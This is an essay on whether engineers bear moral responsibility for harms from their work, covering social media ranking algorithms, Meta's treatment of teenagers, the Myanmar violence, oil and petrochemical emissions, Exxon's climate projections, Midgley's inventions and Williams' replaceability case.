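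For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023 to stick to either the chronological feed or the one ranked by X's own algorithm for about seven weeks. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative in their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, about enough to move someone from the middle of the population to the 55th percentile. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and dislike of the other side did not change.

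People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their views. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm had introduced users to conservative activists, and those who followed them kept seeing their posts after the algorithm was off. This could explain why the 2020 experiments found no change in views, since they too took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years. The explanation is uncertain, because people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may be easier to influence in this way. The results also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, on a platform whose owner has strong political opinions.

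The longest experiment is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), in which Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. On average, the new rankings reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees on the thermometer. They had no detectable effect on well-being or support for political violence. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, so a company would not necessarily lose much of its audience by adopting a healthier ranking.

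Other studies find smaller effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments on YouTube in which slanted recommendations had no consistent effect on people's opinions. *Consensus or conflict*, a review of research on recommendation systems, finds more evidence that these systems change what people see than what they think. Together, the experiments suggest that ranking can shift people's politics over weeks or months, but usually only slightly.

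### What short experiments can miss

In all these experiments, researchers changed some people's feeds and compared those people with others in the same country whose feeds they had left alone, so they could not detect effects that reached both groups equally. Suppose engagement ranking had made every politician more aggressive, and this had lowered everyone's opinion of the other party by five degrees, including people who never use Facebook. If each user's own feed lowered it by one more degree, an experiment would detect only that one degree. The Polish party's turn to negative posts suggests that something like this happens, but one party's estimate is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

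Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, partly for this reason. People who are less polarised also share less polarising posts with their friends, and the browser extension could not reach phones, where most people scroll. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the 2020 project, said they did not know why the changes had made no difference, but suggested that a few months might be too short or that the platforms had already been around for too long.

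None of this shows that the missing effect is large. Hostility between American parties was growing long before Facebook existed, as a company spokesman pointed out in 2021. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that hostility between parties fell over recent decades in Germany and Sweden, where people adopted the internet as readily as Americans did. A developer who worked on the 2018 ranking has probably contributed to political hostility, but nobody can say how much.

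### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began killing Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and burning their villages. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. A year later, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported that an estimate of 10,000 deaths was conservative. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. It also called the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission asked for an independent investigation of how far posts had led to violence, which it did not claim to know.

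Facebook commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which concluded in November 2018 that a minority of users had used the platform to incite violence and that the company had not done enough to prevent it. Facebook said it agreed.

The army would very probably have attacked without Facebook, since it had already driven about 200,000 Rohingya out of the country in 1978 and a similar number in the early 1990s. Still, years of posts that described the Rohingya as vermin or invaders may have made other people readier to join in or to look away. Some philosophers would call this a contribution to the wrong even if the killing would have happened anyway.

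It is harder to say what ranking engineers contributed. The January 2018 overhaul came after the worst of the violence, so it cannot have contributed to it. But Facebook was already ranking posts by engagement, and in 2017 it began to count reaction emojis five times as much as likes. The clearest failure was in moderation. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two Burmese speakers were reviewing posts for the company, when activists and researchers were already warning its staff about hatred of the Rohingya. A ranking engineer in California could not read the posts and had no particular reason to know about the warnings, but the executives who heard them could have hired more Burmese speakers.

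### Teenagers

Depression and self-harm among American teenagers, especially girls, have increased since the early 2010s, when smartphones and Instagram became popular. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames phones and social media for much of this. Candice Odgers, who studies adolescents' mental health, replied in *Nature* that most studies find small or mixed associations, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that existing studies did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the whole population.

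Studies that can separate cause from effect do find some harm, mostly in young adults. *Social Media and Mental Health*, a 2022 paper by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges between 2004 and 2006 to measure its effect on students. Their mental health worsened by about 0.09 standard deviations once Facebook arrived, apparently because they compared themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook had no ranked feed for nearly all of that time, so ranking cannot be the whole problem. In an experiment, Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid users to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook made users feel better by 0.06 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.04, and most of the Instagram effect seemed to come from women under 25.

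Small averages can hide serious harm to a few people. If Instagram worsened the mental health of one girl in twenty by half a standard deviation and did not affect the others, the average effect would be 0.025 standard deviations, which most studies could not detect. Some harms can also be identified without mental health statistics. In a survey that Instagram ran in 2021, about one in eight users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. Users chose to send those messages, but the app's designers decided who could message whom.

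Judging by the evidence, social media probably harms some teenagers, perhaps badly, but its effect on the average teenager is small or uncertain.

### What the staff knew, and when

Several designers of famous features have said they regret them. Aza Raskin designed infinite scroll in 2006 so readers would not have to click to the next page. He later said he felt guilty about how much of people's time it consumed. Justin Rosenstein and Leah Pearlman helped create Facebook's Like button, which launched in 2009. Rosenstein later described likes as "bright dings of pseudo-pleasure", and Pearlman installed software to block her own news feed. Chris Wetherell, who built Twitter's retweet button, compared it to handing a loaded weapon to a four-year-old.

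The engineers' regret is weak evidence that they could have foreseen the harm. The Like button was meant to make it easy for people to be pleasant to each other, and in 2009 it would have been hard to guess that a model would one day be trained on the likes. Their remorse looks more like agent-regret, which people can feel about harm they caused without being at fault, than an admission of fault. They may also find it slightly flattering to think that their own button caused a whole social problem.

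The people who worked on ranking after 2018 knew much more. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. That may well have been true in January 2018. By the summer, surveys showed that many users thought their feeds had got worse. Data scientists on the integrity team, whose job was to improve the quality of content, then wrote that the new approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. In April 2019 one of them proposed limiting posts that reach people through long chains of reshares. Another proposal that year would have cut the value of reaction emojis, but The Hill reported that staff dropped it at the last moment.

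In the spring of 2020 Facebook reduced the boost for posts likely to travel down such chains, but only for civic and health information. It was going further in only a few countries, including Myanmar and Ethiopia. Anna Stepanov, who led the team proposing the changes, presented a wider version to Zuckerberg. According to her memo of the meeting, he was open to testing it, but the company would not launch it if that meant a material loss of the interactions Facebook was trying to increase.

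Lars Backstrom, the vice-president of engineering in charge of ranking, replied that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the integrity team existed to deal with this. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it would gradually give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said the drawbacks of relying on engagement for such subjects had come to outweigh the benefits. Facebook's data scientists had said something similar nearly three years earlier.

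By 2019, Instagram's staff had evidence that the app might harm some teenagers. According to one internal slide, which *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that among girls struggling with each of eleven other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. The objection is reasonable, and surveys of this kind cannot establish causes. But anyone who had read the slide knew that the app might be harming some girls.

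### Arturo Béjar's testimony

Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, where he worked against cyberbullying. He returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021 to study the well-being of teenagers on Instagram. In August 2026 he was the first witness in a federal trial in Oakland, California, in which four states accused Meta of designing its apps to hook young people and of misleading the public about their safety.

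Béjar testified that performance reviews and pay for people who built Meta's products depended mostly on how many people used them and for how long, and that safety was "an afterthought", according to ABC News' *Ex-Meta engineer says Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on kids* (2026). He called features such as autoplay videos unsafe for teenagers, and said that the company designed notifications to bring people back. He described its attitude to children under 13, whom the apps officially exclude, as "don't ask, don't tell". Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026) reports his claim that Meta could have flagged potentially millions of these children but held back because keeping them would be more profitable in the long run.

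Béjar also said that "Take a Break", which Instagram launched in 2021 to remind people to stop scrolling, was "designed to fail", according to The New Indian Express' *Meta safety tools 'designed to fail', former employee tells landmark US trial* (2026). Users have to turn the feature on themselves, and the reminders are easy to ignore.

Meta denies the states' claims. Its lawyer Paul Schmidt told the jury that the company had recognised that people can struggle with social media and had tried to make tools to help them. A week later, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its safety record and objected to a plaintiffs' lawyer's emphasis on how few people used the break feature, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). Having said that it recognised the problem and responded to it, Meta cannot also say that it did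 not know.

Under cross-examination, Béjar conceded that Meta employed hundreds of people on safety, some of them well qualified. He also conceded that he had not worked directly with Zuckerberg during his second period there and that, as a contractor, he had lacked access to some of the company's resources. He is a committed critic who has testified against Meta at four trials, one of which, in New Mexico, ended with $942 million in damages and penalties. His account of pay and promotion deserves more weight than his account of Zuckerberg's motives because it comes from long experience as a director. Another witness, Meta researcher Elena Davis, supported him on the design of the product by reading out a passage from her own report, in which she had written that the company could make Facebook less habit-forming.

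He conceded that he had helped his teenage daughter set up an Instagram account without realising what would happen to her there, including sexist comments about her body. If someone who had spent years working on cyberbullying at Facebook did not foresee this for his own child, it would be harsh to blame a new developer for failing to foresee it for strangers.

### Which engineers had knowledge and a choice

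Blame usually requires competence, causal contribution, knowledge and choice. The engineers' competence is not in doubt, and whether they contributed depends on the harm in question. The remaining questions are what they knew and what choice they had.

Raskin, Rosenstein, Pearlman and Wetherell had a choice about what they built but knew very little about the harm it could cause, so blaming them makes little sense. They can still be expected to explain what they built and help improve it, as Raskin has done by co-founding a campaign for more humane technology.

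The developers who set the 2018 weights were perhaps careless at first about political hostility, because they could have asked what else gets people commenting. The case against them is stronger after the data scientists' memos began to circulate. Many employees could read such memos on the company's internal network, so a ranking developer who still knew nothing in 2020 had probably not looked. Zuckerberg decided which changes to launch, but she could have backed the integrity team's proposals or moved to other work, at a time when Silicon Valley was short of engineers. If she did neither, she shares some blame, though it cannot be very much, for a harm of unknown size.

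The data scientists on the integrity team knew the most but had the least power. They recorded their findings, proposed remedies and took them to the top of the company, and they do not seem to have owed more than that in their role. Backstrom and Zuckerberg had both the knowledge and the power to choose. Zuckerberg wrote the first version of Facebook, but he made these decisions as chief executive.

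For the harm in Myanmar, almost no engineer in California meets the knowledge condition, though the executives who knew of the warnings and did not hire enough Burmese speakers do.

Teenagers are the hardest case. From about 2019, the people who worked on Instagram's features for young users could have known that some girls said the app made them feel worse. Those reports were reason enough to ask whether break reminders should be on by default, even without proof of an average effect. Some developers may have asked and been told no, and if Béjar is right, their pay depended on that answer. This helps explain why others might have stayed silent, but it is a weaker excuse, because a well-paid developer who risks only a smaller bonus can still choose to speak up.

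The accusation about children under 13 does not depend on disputed psychology. Federal law forbids companies to collect data from these children without their parents' consent, and the states accuse Meta of doing so routinely, which Meta denies. A charge of complicity requires a definite wrong, and breaking this law would be one. If the states are right, an engineer who knew that the company could find these children's accounts, and knew why it did not look, was helping it to break the law.

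## Did oil and petrochemical engineers cause harm, and could they have known?

Researchers have run experiments on whether ranked feeds make people more hostile and still disagree, but hardly anyone disputes that burning oil releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet. Scientists can estimate how much warming, lost income and death result from a given number of tonnes. It is harder to decide who is responsible for those emissions and what an engineer on a rig could have known in 1975 or 1995.

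### From the rock to the exhaust pipe

Geophysicists search for oil by sending sound waves into the ground and mapping the echoes. Drilling engineers plan wells to check what is there, and reservoir engineers may plan to pump in water or gas to push the oil out. At the refinery, process engineers boil the crude into fractions and break up the heavier ones to get more petrol, diesel and jet fuel. All of this takes energy, so it produces carbon dioxide. Some methane, a much more powerful greenhouse gas, also leaks from valves and pipes. Where no pipeline can carry gas away from a well, operators often burn it there, which is called flaring.

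Most of the carbon dioxide from oil is released when customers burn it in engines and boilers. Burning a barrel releases about 0.43 tonnes, while extracting, shipping and refining it releases very roughly 0.1 tonnes, though some fields are far dirtier than others. Companies report emissions from their own operations as "scope 1" and emissions from customers' use of their products as part of "scope 3". Engineers can do a good deal to reduce operational emissions, for instance by fitting better seals or collecting gas instead of flaring it, but they can prevent the emissions from burning the oil only by leaving it in the ground.

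Production accounts for a larger share of carbon dioxide emissions for petrochemicals than for fuels. A steam cracker heats ethane or naphtha, which come from gas and oil, to about 850°C to break them into ethylene, the raw material of polyethylene, the most common plastic. Making a tonne of polyethylene emits about two tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning it as waste emits another three, but if it goes to landfill, most of its carbon stays there for a very long time. Ammonia, the basis of nitrogen fertiliser, contains no carbon, so all its carbon dioxide comes from production, about two tonnes for each tonne made from natural gas. Soil microbes then turn some of the fertiliser into nitrous oxide, another greenhouse gas. An ammonia engineer therefore has much more control over her product's carbon dioxide than a reservoir engineer has, and much less reason to blame the customer.

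### Tying warming to one company

Attribution science estimates how much of a climate harm is due to particular emissions. Until recently, researchers mostly asked how much global warming as a whole had worsened a particular heatwave or flood. In 2025, two groups writing in *Nature* linked the damage to individual producers of coal, oil, gas and cement, which they call "carbon majors".

*Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) estimated how much richer the world would be without the warming caused by a given company's fuel. The researchers counted the emissions of 111 producers, including those from burning what the companies sold. They ran a simple climate model more than a thousand times on the world's total emissions, then again with one company's emissions taken out. The difference between the two sets of runs is that company's share of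 the warming, which for Chevron is about 0.025°C out of more than 1°C by 2020. They then used 80 simulations from larger climate models to estimate how much that warming changed the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region. Finally, they converted hotter days into lost income, using past data on how regional economies grew after extreme heat. Tropical regions lose more than one percentage point of growth for each extra degree on those days, and temperate regions lose much less.

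By this method, extreme heat caused by the 111 companies cost the world $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020. Chevron's share was $1.98 trillion, with a likely range of about $0.8 trillion to $3.6 trillion. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the climate and how heat affects growth.

Callahan and Mankin assumed that economies recover from a heatwave within two or three years. A group led by Marshall Burke found in March 2026 that the effects of a very hot year can last much longer. The group put the damage from Saudi Aramco's emissions between 1988 and 2015 at $3 trillion by 2020, and at as much as $64 trillion by 2100 if the gas stays in the air, according to Stanford University's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* (2026). Including the long-run effects nearly quintupled the group's estimate. But the economists Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities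 for the social cost of carbon*, call an earlier model by Burke misspecified and say that it overstates the damage in hot countries.

In the other *Nature* paper, *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (2025), Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues studied 213 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023, drawn from a disaster database. For each, they collected the average temperature of the same region on the same dates in every year since 1950, and fitted a curve showing how the odds of extreme heat change as the planet warms. They used the curve to compare the odds of the heatwave in today's climate with those in the climate of 1850–1900. They then used a climate model to estimate how much of the warming came from each of 180 producers.

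Climate change made all 213 heatwaves hotter and more likely. It made 55 of them at least 10,000 times more likely, and the group describes these as virtually impossible without climate change. The 180 producers together account for 0.67°C of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023 and for about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity. Even the smallest, the Russian coal company Elgaugol, by itself made 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely.

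That last result is less damning than it sounds. A company that raised a heatwave's yearly odds from one in a billion to one in 100,000 would have made it 10,000 times more likely, but it would still almost never happen. The companies' lists of heatwaves also overlap. According to Carbon Brief, the former Soviet Union's emissions cross the same threshold for 53 heatwaves and Saudi Aramco's for 51, so nearly all of the 55 "impossible" heatwaves must be on both lists. The multiples are also uncertain. For the Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021, the central estimate is that climate change raised the odds more than 10,000-fold, but the lower end of the range is sevenfold. The estimates of added heat are more certain, and they are small. Aramco's emissions made the heatwaves about 0.04°C hotter on average.

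Small contributions still count, because warming has no threshold like the one in Björnsson's lake. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, estimates that warming rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions, by about 0.45°C for each trillion tonnes. Abram, Maher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quantifying the regional to global climate impacts of individual fossil fuel projects* that this also holds for single projects. They examined the Scarborough gas project off north-western Australia, whose developers had called its emissions "negligible" and said nobody could link them to any particular effect. Its gas will release 876 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over the project's life, enough to warm the planet by about 0.0004°C. Abram and colleagues calculate that this warming, though too small for a thermometer to detect, would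 leave some 356,000 more people living in climates hotter or colder than those in which human societies have usually thrived.

An engineer on such a project has therefore contributed to the harm by almost any test, including the strictest. Whether she made a difference is a separate question, which depends on whether the project would have gone ahead without her.

### One oil field and 500 engineers

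An oil field that yields 200 million barrels over its life supplies about two days of the world's oil use. Producing and burning that oil emits roughly half a tonne of carbon dioxide per barrel, or 100 million tonnes in all, after allowing for the oil that ends up as plastic or asphalt. By the straight-line rule, that warms the planet by 0.000045°C.

The "mortality cost of carbon" is the number of extra deaths caused by emitting one more tonne. Bressler introduced the measure in *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) by adding deaths from heat and cold to a standard model of the climate and the economy. He estimated that if the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100, every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 will cause one extra death. If governments hold warming to 2.4°C, he estimated one extra death for every 9,318 tonnes, because each extra fraction of a degree kills fewer people in a cooler world.

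In *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, Bressler (2025) used a newer model that works country by country and counts deaths up to 2300. It estimates one death for every 7,309 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted if people become less vulnerable to heat as they grow richer, and one for every 2,542 tonnes if they don't.

The last column below divides the deaths equally among 500 engineers, an invented but plausible number for the people who planned, built and ran the field.

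| Estimate | Tonnes per death | Deaths from the field | Deaths per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressler 2021, 4.1°C of warming | 4,434 | 22,600 | 45 |
| Bressler 2021, 2.4°C of warming | 9,318 | 10,700 | 21 |
| Bressler 2025, vulnerability falls | 7,309 | 13,700 | 27 |
| Bressler 2025, vulnerability unchanged | 2,542 | 39,300 | 79 |

Twenty-seven deaths is a shocking number to attribute to someone who spent her career planning wells. It gives a sense of scale, since one person's part can be a tiny share of all warming and still amount to many deaths. But it is a poor measure of blame, for reasons beyond the guess about staff.

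### What the figure per head leaves out

The estimates are very uncertain. In 2021 Bressler's high estimate was three times his central one, and his low estimate was below zero, meaning that extra warming would prevent more deaths from cold than it caused from heat. On the low estimate, the field would prevent 17,100 deaths, or 34 per engineer. Few researchers expect warming to save lives on balance worldwide, but it does so in cold places. Abram and colleagues expect the Scarborough project to cause 484 more deaths from heat in Europe by the end of the century, but only 118 more deaths after subtracting the fall in deaths from cold. Their range for the second figure also extends below zero.

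The Scarborough project allows a rough check of the two methods. Bressler's newer central rate implies that the project would cause about 120,000 deaths worldwide, about 2% of them (2,400) in Europe. He finds that half of all deaths come within a century, so up to 1,200 Europeans might die in that time, which could still be several times Abram and colleagues' figure. Some of the gap is expected, because their estimate relies on records from 854 cities and stops at 2100. But the two methods don't agree closely enough for an engineer to know whether her share is five deaths or 50.

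Correcting other omissions would raise the figure. Bressler counts only deaths from temperature, which leaves out deaths from floods, storms, failed harvests and air pollution. Quilcaille and colleagues cite an estimate that air pollution from fossil fuels kills about five million people a year.

The table also assigns all the emissions from a barrel to the people who produced it. One could assign the same half tonne to the driver who burned it, the engineers who designed her car or the government that built the motorway. If each group took full responsibility, the same deaths would be counted several times. Assigning the 500 engineers only the emissions from production, about 20 million tonnes, would lower the newer central figure to between five and six deaths each. Neither rule is obviously right. Burke and his colleagues treat the split between producers and consumers as a judgement call,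 as Stanford University's account acknowledges, and Nature Asia reports their view that a calculated damage is not necessarily a debt. Quilcaille similarly told *Nature* that, as a scientist, he could not assign legal responsibility, according to Gizmodo.

Callahan and Mankin remove a company's emissions but assume its rivals would not have sold more oil. Without a given oil field, the price would rise a little, other producers would pump more, and drivers would use slightly less. If rivals would have replaced half the field's barrels, the field added only half the deaths otherwise attributed to it. The same reasoning applies to an individual engineer whom the company could have replaced.

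Even if the average were correct, it would not show what each engineer did. It assigns the same 27 deaths to an engineer who persuaded her managers to stop flaring as to one who never raised the issue.

### The benefits of energy

The most important omission is the benefits of oil. It ran ambulances, tractors and fishing boats, and carried people to work. Fertiliser made from natural gas helps grow food for about half the world's population. Agarwala and Tol stress that abundant energy and food are certainly beneficial, and that early warming may have been too. Callahan and Mankin agree that fossil fuels have produced immense prosperity, but they leave it out of their calculations and say the companies have already been paid handsomely for it.

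Comparing a barrel's price with the harm it does gives a crude sense of the balance. People who buy oil at, say, $70 a barrel value it at $70 or more. The usual measure of the harm is the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the total damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Bressler gets $237 a tonne using the US Environmental Protection Agency's method, which gives more weight to lives in richer countries. That is nearly $120 a barrel, more than marginal buyers would pay for the oil. He gets $3,567 a tonne when he counts a dollar lost by a poor person as worse than a dollar lost by a rich one. Agarwala and Tol use about $2 a tonne, or about a dollar a barrel, because they assume that countries suffer proportionately less damage as they grow richer. They concede that their figure is lower than most in the literature.

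So whether the defence succeeds depends on which economist one believes and how much one thinks a poor person's life is worth. I think the very low estimate needs the most justification, but an engineer would not be foolish to trust it. Even a high social cost does not make every barrel harmful on balance. Diesel for a hospital generator is worth far more than $70 to the patients, though petrol for an idling car is worth much less.

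The benefits also go mostly to people other than those who die. Bressler finds that 83% of the deaths from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide fall in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and only 2% in the whole western hemisphere. ProPublica, drawing on his work, reports that Niger and Somalia, which have emitted very little, face the highest death rates from rising temperatures. Callahan and Mankin compare oil companies to a drug manufacturer, which is not excused from warning about side effects even though its medicine may do a lot of good. The comparison is rather generous to oil companies, because a patient gets both the benefit and the side effects, while a farm labourer in Niger gets mostly the harm from other people's fuel use.

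The defence also gets weaker with time. In 1960 nobody could have run a lorry fleet or an airline without oil. But a field planned today may still be pumping in 2050, and electric cars already made up more than a fifth of the world's new car sales in 2024. Engineers who design a field now have to justify choosing oil over the alternatives, which is much harder than justifying it over having no energy. Ammonia engineers still have a stronger case, since the world cannot yet make enough fertiliser without gas or coal.

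### What Exxon's scientists predicted

In 2015 journalists found memos showing that Exxon's scientists had been warning executives about global warming since at least 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (*Science*, 2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how accurate the warnings were. They found 16 separate temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003, in 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with outside researchers.

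Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures later recorded, up to 2019. They compared warming over time, and also warming relative to the strength of the greenhouse effect, so that wrong guesses about future emissions would not count against a model. Between 63% and 83% of the projections matched what happened within the margin of error. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as in university and government models.

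The group gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast that temperatures will not change. A perfect projection scores 100%. Exxon's averaged between 67% and 75%, and one from 1985 scored 99%, according to Fortune (2023). The company's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted that human-caused warming would first be detectable in 2000, give or take five years. Most of Mobil's and ExxonMobil's public statements, meanwhile, encouraged doubt.

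Two of the three researchers have advised plaintiffs suing oil companies and supported campaigns against the industry, so they are not neutral. That matters for how they describe the company's motives, but much less for the projections, which are public, so anyone can compare them with the temperature record.

Exxon knew roughly as much about climate change as academic scientists did. An engineer in the field could not read the 1982 briefing that Exxon circulated to its managers, but she could have read the same conclusions in journals, where some of the company's own scientists were publishing by then.

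### What a field engineer could have known

Historians have written much more about Exxon's scientists and executives than about its engineers on rigs and in refineries. Probably very few field engineers in 1980 had read a climate paper. Their training and work didn't require it, and a reservoir engineer's journals dealt with the flow of oil through rock. Their employers knew more. Supran and colleagues note that the industry's American trade association had been aware of possible warming since at least the 1950s, and the French oil company Total since at least the 1970s.

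Decades later, many engineers still disagreed about the cause of climate change. Lianne Lefsrud of the University of Alberta and a co-author surveyed members of the province's professional association for engineers and geoscientists, in an area that depends largely on oil and gas. Members seemed split, and the researchers identified five distinct positions, one of which was that nature overwhelms anything people do (University of Alberta, 2013). Some cited their own training to dismiss colleagues who disagreed. According to Energy Daily, support for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions, came especially from younger women employed by government, while older men, mostly at oil and gas companies, tended to disagree. The Pew Research Center reports that in a survey from about 2008, 82% of Earth scientists, and 98% of those with the most direct climate expertise, said that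 human activity was a significant factor in changing temperatures.

The Alberta engineers had heard the claim and rejected it, so they were not ignorant in the way John was when he mistook the treadmill button for a light switch. A sincere false belief can excuse someone, but less so if they had good evidence available and their salary depended on ignoring it. The industry did not force this view on them either. According to the Niskanen Center, a consultancy surveyed 474 people in oil and gas companies and found that most thought climate change was real, industrial emissions were an important cause and a carbon tax was the best answer.

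Engineers who believed their employer's misleading advertisements were partly victims of the deception, so they have a better excuse than those who wrote the advertisements. But the excuse is only partial, because oil companies were never the only source of information about the climate.

Researchers have proposed several dates for when people should have known. Agarwala and Tol mention 1827, 1896, 1985 and 1995 without choosing between them. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how far carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, but that date is far too early, since he expected the change to take many centuries and rather welcomed it. Burke and his colleagues count from 1990, around the time governments agreed the first UN climate treaty. Callahan and Mankin also test 1977, the year of Exxon's first successful projection of global warming.

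For Exxon's executives and climate scientists, ignorance stopped being an excuse around 1980. For a field engineer, a date between 1988 and 1995 seems fair. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that warming had begun, and newspapers all over the world reported it. In 1992 more than 150 governments signed the climate treaty in Rio de Janeiro. In 1995 the UN's climate panel concluded that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. An engineer who planned an oil field after that had no such excuse, even without access to Exxon's models, because newspapers had reported that burning oil was probably helping to cause serious harm.

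Callahan and Mankin calculate, for three start dates, the heat losses due to a hypothetical emitter responsible for 5% of the world's emissions. The losses are $4.2 trillion counting from 1850, $3.3 trillion from 1977, and $2.5 trillion from 1990. Even the latest start date therefore removes only about 40% of the losses, because the world has emitted so much since then. An engineer who designed a field in 1975 also often kept working on it, or on the next one, into the 1990s. She may be blameless for the original design, but what she didn't know in 1975 doesn't excuse her later decisions to extend the field.

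### Midgley's two inventions

The American engineer Thomas Midgley made two products that did enormous harm, but only one, leaded petrol, reflects badly on him. In 1921, at General Motors, he found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and Midgley himself took time off in early 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens more became ill after exposure to tetraethyl lead at a plant in New Jersey. Midgley then held a press conference at which he washed his hands in the liquid and breathed its vapour for a minute to show that it was safe.

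Public health experts warned in 1925 that exhaust fumes would spread lead through the cities. General Motors also knew that blending alcohol into petrol would reduce knocking, but it could make much less money from alcohol. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. The sociologist Michael McFarland and his colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans then living by a total of about 824 million points. Nobody in 1924 could have foreseen that number, but Midgley could foresee that lead would poison some people, because it already had.

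In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues turned to refrigerators, which then used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride that sometimes leaked and killed people in their homes. The team developed a chlorofluorocarbon, which was neither flammable nor toxic, and Midgley demonstrated this by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. By the standards of the time it was excellent safety engineering. But chlorofluorocarbons are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and the chlorine destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, thirty years after Midgley died.

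In both cases Midgley tested the product on himself for a minute or so in front of an audience. This could reveal a fast-acting poison, but not a slow one or damage to the ozone layer. Nobody then had reason to run a better test on the refrigerant, but the lead demonstration was for show, because Midgley already had better evidence from his own illness.

Oil was at first more like the refrigerant, because the engineers who opened the great fields of the early twentieth century had no good reason to expect a warmer planet. It became more like the lead, because those who planned new fields in the late 1990s did have good reason. The makers of the refrigerant, chlorofluorocarbons, went through the same change faster. After 1974 they could no longer say that nobody knew, although the manufacturer DuPont disputed the science for more than a decade. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production,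 and chemists developed substitutes that worked in much the same machines. An oil engineer who accepts the evidence has no such substitute, apart from biofuels and synthetic fuels that are still scarce or expensive, and this changes what one can ask of her. She can still cut leaks and flaring, argue inside the company against opening the next field, or take her knowledge of wells and rock to geothermal energy, where drilling is also most of the work.

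## Does refusing the work change anything?

If an oil engineer leaves for geothermal energy, her company will probably replace her within months and will probably still develop the field she was planning. According to the replaceability argument, taking a harmful job changes little because someone else would take it. Davis replies that engineers' shared standards make them hard to replace, but that does little to answer the argument for oil jobs. In some jobs the replacement would even do more harm than the person who refused.

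### George the chemist

The best-known case of this kind is in *A critique of utilitarianism*, by the British philosopher Bernard Williams (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless. He also knows that the job will otherwise go to a man with no such scruples, who would speed up the research.

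A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they add to everyone's well-being, would say George should clearly take the job. His family would have money, and the weapons would arrive later than if his rival took it.

Williams thinks this answer is wrong. He is less sure about a companion case. Jim, a traveller in South America, comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. Williams suspects that Jim should do it, but he objects to any theory that makes the decision obvious.

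Williams argues that utilitarianism leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. It relies instead on what he calls negative responsibility. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) explains that this makes people responsible even for things that others do. If George were a utilitarian, he would have to drop his opposition to chemical weapons and take the job whenever somebody keener was waiting for it, so other people's plans would decide how he lived. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning his ability to act on the convictions that matter most to him. Forge went much further by denying that anyone is to blame for failing to prevent harm.

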